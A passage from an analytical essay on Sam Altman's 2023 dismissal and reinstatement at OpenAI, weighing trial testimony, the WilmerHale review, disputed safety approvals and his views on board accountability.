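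Molo began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. Altman said "I believe so", then changed his answer to yes. Molo then said that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he also denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying".

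These general denials do little to rebut the detailed accusations, though a witness under hostile questioning may be wise to stick to them. When asked about several of the detailed accusations, Altman has said he doesn't remember.

### The WilmerHale review and whether the dismissal was justified

The new board's special committee hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. The firm's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, its advisers and OpenAI executives. They examined the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board and others they identified themselves.

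OpenAI reported in its summary that the lawyers had found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors led to the firing. They also found that the announcement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales", and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the speed of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners.

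They criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable and without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had expected the firing to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

The finding that the announcement accurately recounted the directors' reasons means that they did dismiss Altman because they thought he lacked candour. It does not settle whether they were right, but it counts against any suggestion that the official reason was a pretext, for instance for keeping their own board seats.

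The lawyers also concluded that the board had acted "within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors were therefore allowed but not obliged to fire him, and the published findings leave open whether they should have. The special committee went further than the lawyers, endorsing the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman and expressing "full confidence" in them. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, described the board as trying to close the door on the affair.

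Taylor and D'Angelo, who commissioned the review, both had business ties to OpenAI. Taylor's start-up, Sierra, and D'Angelo's Quora ran chatbots that relied partly on its technology, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. These ties make the lack of a full report more of a problem, though they don't discredit the findings, and D'Angelo had originally voted to dismiss Altman.

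Farrow and Marantz wrote that the inquiry produced no written report, only oral briefings, and that many current and former employees were shocked at how little OpenAI had disclosed. According to thezvi's account of their article, the inquiry focused on possible crimes and on finding a way to clear Altman. OpenAI had described a broader review. Without a written report, outsiders can't tell which description is closer to the truth.

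Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his return had received the oral briefings. An anonymous person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Altman had stated only a belief, which could be mistaken without being a lie. The new directors would know whether anyone briefed them. Some board members told the magazine that doubts about the review might make another investigation necessary.

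One outside expert, former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, told the jury in the Musk trial that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that failing to give the board complete and reliable information is unacceptable. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. He assumed that the facts Molo gave him were true, so his opinion supports the firing only if one already accepts the directors' account.

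Altman has said the least about this last question. He told Bloomberg that he respected the old directors' conviction but "totally" disagreed with their conclusions and actions. He has also criticised how they carried out the firing, and the WilmerHale findings largely support him on that point. He has not argued that a chief executive who had done what the directors alleged should have kept his job.

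## What does Altman say about the old board's safety concerns and about governance?

Altman has discussed the old directors' fears more readily than their accusations against him. In a January 2025 Bloomberg Businessweek interview, excerpted by thezvi, he said they were "genuine in their level of conviction and concern about AGI going wrong". He mentioned that one director, whom thezvi identifies as Toner, had told OpenAI's staff during the weekend of the firing that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission. People make fun of her for it, but Altman said it was "what courage of convictions actually looks like". He called the old board's conviction "misplaced but genuine", and added that the directors may have thought AGI was "right around the corner" and that OpenAI wasn't being responsible with it.

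Toner's remark is less extreme than it sounds, because OpenAI's charter includes the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Fortune, 2023). Directors who take that literally have to accept that they should let the company fail in some circumstances.

Altman, by contrast, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that at times that weekend he thought the episode would be "one of the worst things to ever happen for AI safety". He didn't explain why, and Fridman didn't ask. He probably meant the break-up of OpenAI, since he said a few minutes later that his company "very nearly got destroyed". This view is convenient for OpenAI's chief executive, but it has some merit. If the staff had followed him to Microsoft, they would have done much the same work under a board that answers to shareholders.

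He also dismissed a popular rumour that Sutskever had voted to fire him after seeing a frightening breakthrough. "Ilya has not seen AGI," he told Fridman. "None of us have seen AGI." He praised Sutskever for taking safety concerns, including the effects on society, very seriously. His denial looks sound because Toner, who had no reason to protect Altman, also rejected the idea that a technical advance had scared the directors (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

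Altman's generous explanation, that the directors acted out of fear of AGI, doesn't fit what they said at the time. *2023 CEO of the Year*, a TIME profile, reports that they said they had no dispute with him over the safety of OpenAI's products, their commercialisation or the pace of research (Bajekal and Perrigo, 2023). He may well have believed his explanation, since people who joined that board did worry about AGI. But it is also more comfortable for him, because it makes the firing the result of an honest disagreement about the future. If the directors instead acted because they couldn't believe him, the fault may have been his.

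### Was the fear misplaced?

Nine days before the directors fired him, Altman told TIME that the chance of AI wiping out humanity was low and had fallen over the past year. He credited OpenAI's policy of releasing its systems gradually, which he thought had made governments and the public more alert to the risks. In the Bloomberg interview, he said the long-term risks were real but that the only proper way to address them was "to ship product and learn". thezvi thinks gradual release has probably helped so far, but doubts that anyone can make superintelligent systems safe mainly by reacting to problems in current ones.

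Altman also told Fridman that safety would increasingly require the whole company and could not be one team's job. Two months later OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which Sutskever had led with the researcher Jan Leike, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. Fortune (2024) reported that less than ten days later OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board. Leike had by then resigned, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Dissolving the team is consistent with what Altman told Fridman, but a director worried about safety in 2023 would also have predicted roughly this outcome.

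### The disputed safety approvals

Altman discusses safety in terms of what the directors believed, and he treats candour as a separate issue. Some of the most specific accusations against him involve both safety and candour.

Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, described one incident in a book about OpenAI. According to a summary of her account, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. If the account of the enhancements is right, he gave the board false information about a safety check, which the official charge against him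 would cover. The committee's records, if it kept any, should show how many enhancements it approved.

Murati gave the other example under oath, in a video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviews models before release. A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he was telling the truth, and she said no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*; Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). TokenFeed, a small news site, adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and made sure the model went through the review.

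Her answer is good evidence that the statement was false, but weaker evidence that Altman knew it was, because he could have misunderstood a lawyer or taken a casual opinion for a ruling. He also said it to an executive, so it is only indirect evidence of how candid he was with the board. Murati has an interest in the matter because she now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, though Kwon could presumably contradict her if she had invented the exchange.

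The quarrel with Toner also began over safety. In October 2023 she published an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Altman tried to push her off the board, and told one director that another wanted her gone immediately. Two people familiar with the board's discussions told Bajekal and Perrigo that the claim was untrue. Toner later said publicly that he "started lying to other board members" to get rid of her. The two people said the episode was typical of what prompted the firing, though it was not itself the cause. These accounts give some support to thezvi's suspicion, based on inference, that Altman misled directors about one another.

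Altman doesn't appear to have answered either of the approval stories specifically. His closest reply is a general denial in court, where he said he had only been trying to "make safe AI and distribute it to humanity", according to Luciano-Adams. That statement covers his aims but not how many enhancements the committee approved or what the lawyers said.

In March 2024, OpenAI published WilmerHale's finding that concern about product safety did not cause the firing. This is compatible with the stories about safety approvals, because the directors could be alarmed that Altman had misinformed them about who had checked GPT-4 without thinking the model was dangerous. Outside directors depend heavily on the chief executive to tell them whether safety reviews have taken place. If they can't believe him, they can't supervise safety, even if the current product is harmless. So safety was probably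 not the trigger, but it was one of the main reasons his candour mattered so much.

### What Altman thinks was wrong with the board

Altman gave his fullest diagnosis to Fridman, saying that the board had shrunk from nine members to six over about a year and "then we couldn't agree on who to add". By saying "we", he acknowledged that he was part of the disagreement. TIME's sources confirm that the directors argued over how to replace the three who had left. The four directors who fired Altman would have been one vote short of a majority on a full board of nine, so they would have had to win over a newcomer.

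He also said that the old board lacked experienced directors. This may partly explain why the firing went so badly. People who had sat on large boards might still have fired him, but they would probably have warned Microsoft and prepared an explanation for the staff.

Altman's last complaint was that a nonprofit's directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" unless someone writes in other rules, whereas most boards answer to shareholders. When Fridman asked whether the board had too much power, Altman replied that boards are supposed to have a lot, without plainly saying yes. Two months earlier at Davos, he had also said that whatever body oversees him "has got to have some accountability too", as Pringle reported.

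His remedies are mostly about who sits on the board. He credited Taylor with the idea of recruiting directors "in slates", meaning several at once, so that the group has the right mix of expertise even if no single member has all of it. He wanted people who knew nonprofits, people who had run companies, and people with legal and governance expertise. He wanted some technical members, but also others who would ask how OpenAI could deploy its systems to help people most, because he thought technologists tend to overrate technical understanding.

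Altman also wanted directors with a track record. He said that for some jobs he ignores a candidate's past and looks only at the "slope", or how fast the person is improving, but that for directors he cares more about the "Y-intercept", or where the person already stands.

The three outsiders who joined the board in March 2024 fit this description closely. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had been chief executive of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been general counsel of Sony, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. All three had sat on the boards of public companies. Their appointment addresses Altman's complaint about experience, but a more experienced board can still be accountable only to itself.

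### What would it mean to answer to the world?

To fix that, Altman said he would like OpenAI's board "to answer to the world as a whole", and added, "as much as that's a practical thing". Directors normally answer to people who can demand information from them and vote them out, but the world as a whole has no way to do either. The charter already gave the old board a duty to humanity, and its members could reasonably say they were acting on it when they fired him. But if nobody can enforce that duty, directors are free to decide for themselves what humanity needs, which is roughly Altman's complaint.

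A more literal version would give the public some representation. Before the firing, Altman said that the board "needs to be democratised to include all of humanity" over time, according to Analytics India Magazine. He didn't say who would vote or how. Soon after his return, he acknowledged how little he had worked out, telling TIME that it would be great if "an oracle" would reveal the best structure for humanity.

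Governments are the most practical candidate. State attorneys general already supervise charities on the public's behalf, and Altman has often asked for more public control over AI. In June 2023 he proposed requiring developers of models above a certain level of capability to undergo certification, external audits and safety tests. He told Fridman that no company should make these decisions and that governments needed to set "rules of the road", though he expected people to accuse him of wanting rules that would protect OpenAI.

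Toner and McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed Altman, agree with him that AI companies need rules from outside. In a 2024 article for the Economist, which Hetzner quoted, they wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI. But rules limiting what OpenAI may build and release wouldn't make its directors answerable to anyone for hiring or firing a chief executive, so Altman's phrase still describes an aspiration.

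### Can a board dismiss Altman?

Altman used to cite the board's power over him as a reason for reassurance. When an interviewer at the Bloomberg Technology Summit in June 2023 asked whether the world should trust him, he answered, "You shouldn't," according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. He pointed out that he had no special voting shares and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The directors fired him five months later, and he returned within days.

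He has since described that power in different ways. At Davos in January 2024, when the interviewer reminded him of the remark, he replied that "The board did that" and that the directors "did have all of the power there". Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president who was with him, interjected that pressure from employees had brought him back. By March his view was closer to hers. He conceded to Fridman that the board's legal power hadn't quite worked in practice, and called this "its own kind of governance failure". He thought he could defend his decision to fight the firing, but admitted that it was now harder to "look you in the eye" and say that the board can just fire him.

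In court in May 2026, Altman fell back on the formal point that the old board had rehired him. The answer he gave Fridman is the most convincing of the three, because it fits what happened and he volunteered it even though it was somewhat against his interest.

OpenAI says the board of its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and dismiss the company's executives, including Altman. Altman has a seat on OpenAI's board, and Musk's lawyers argued that the for-profit company now effectively controls the nonprofit, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Molo asked Altman whether he would ever fire himself, and Altman said he had no current plans to, WIRED reported.

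Altman says the old board was unaccountable, while his critics think the problem was that it could not hold him accountable. Bajekal and Perrigo wrote that his return seemed to show the promised accountability to be "a mirage". Toner argues that the board was weak well before it voted to fire him, because Altman withheld or misrepresented the information it needed. In 2023 Fortune called the same board "extraordinarily powerful". Both descriptions are accurate, because the directors had full legal authority but depended on people being willing to work for the company and finance it.

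The critics' case is stronger when one considers who overruled the board. At Davos, Altman cited the employees' letter as evidence of commitment to the mission, because resigning "would have torched everyone's equity". But OpenAI had planned to let employees sell shares the following week at a valuation of $86 billion, and some stood to make millions. Microsoft had also offered to match the pay of anyone who followed Altman. For an employee who cared mainly about money, signing was a sensible way to get him back and save the share sale. No doubt many signed out of loyalty, or because the directors had explained so little. Either way, the board was held to account by employees and investors with a lot of money at stake, not by "the world as a whole".

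Altman says OpenAI has learned from the episode. In "Reflections", he wrote that good governance takes "a lot of trust and credibility" and thanked people for building "a stronger system of governance". By then, OpenAI had adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, opened an anonymous whistleblower hotline and created a board committee on mission and strategy. thezvi "strongly" disagreed that governance had become stronger, and objected that OpenAI was turning into a normal company while its chief executive predicted technology that would be far from normal.

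Some of these changes address real weaknesses. A hotline might have helped in 2023, when Sutskever was afraid to put his complaints in permanent messages. Altman's point about credibility is also good, since a board that staff respected, and that gave its reasons, might keep enough of them to survive firing a popular chief executive. But none of the reforms prevents nearly all the staff from threatening to leave, which is what defeated the old board, and the new board has not tested its power.

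At the trial Altman offered different evidence, testifying that the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $200 billion and that the nonprofit was funding work on Alzheimer's disease and on helping society withstand the effects of AI, The Mendocino Voice reported. Marc Toberoff, another of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that the nonprofit had been "an illusion" from 2018 to 2024, with no employees. Even if Altman is right about what the money can do, a rich foundation may be no better able than the old board to remove a chief executive whom the staff and investors want to keep.
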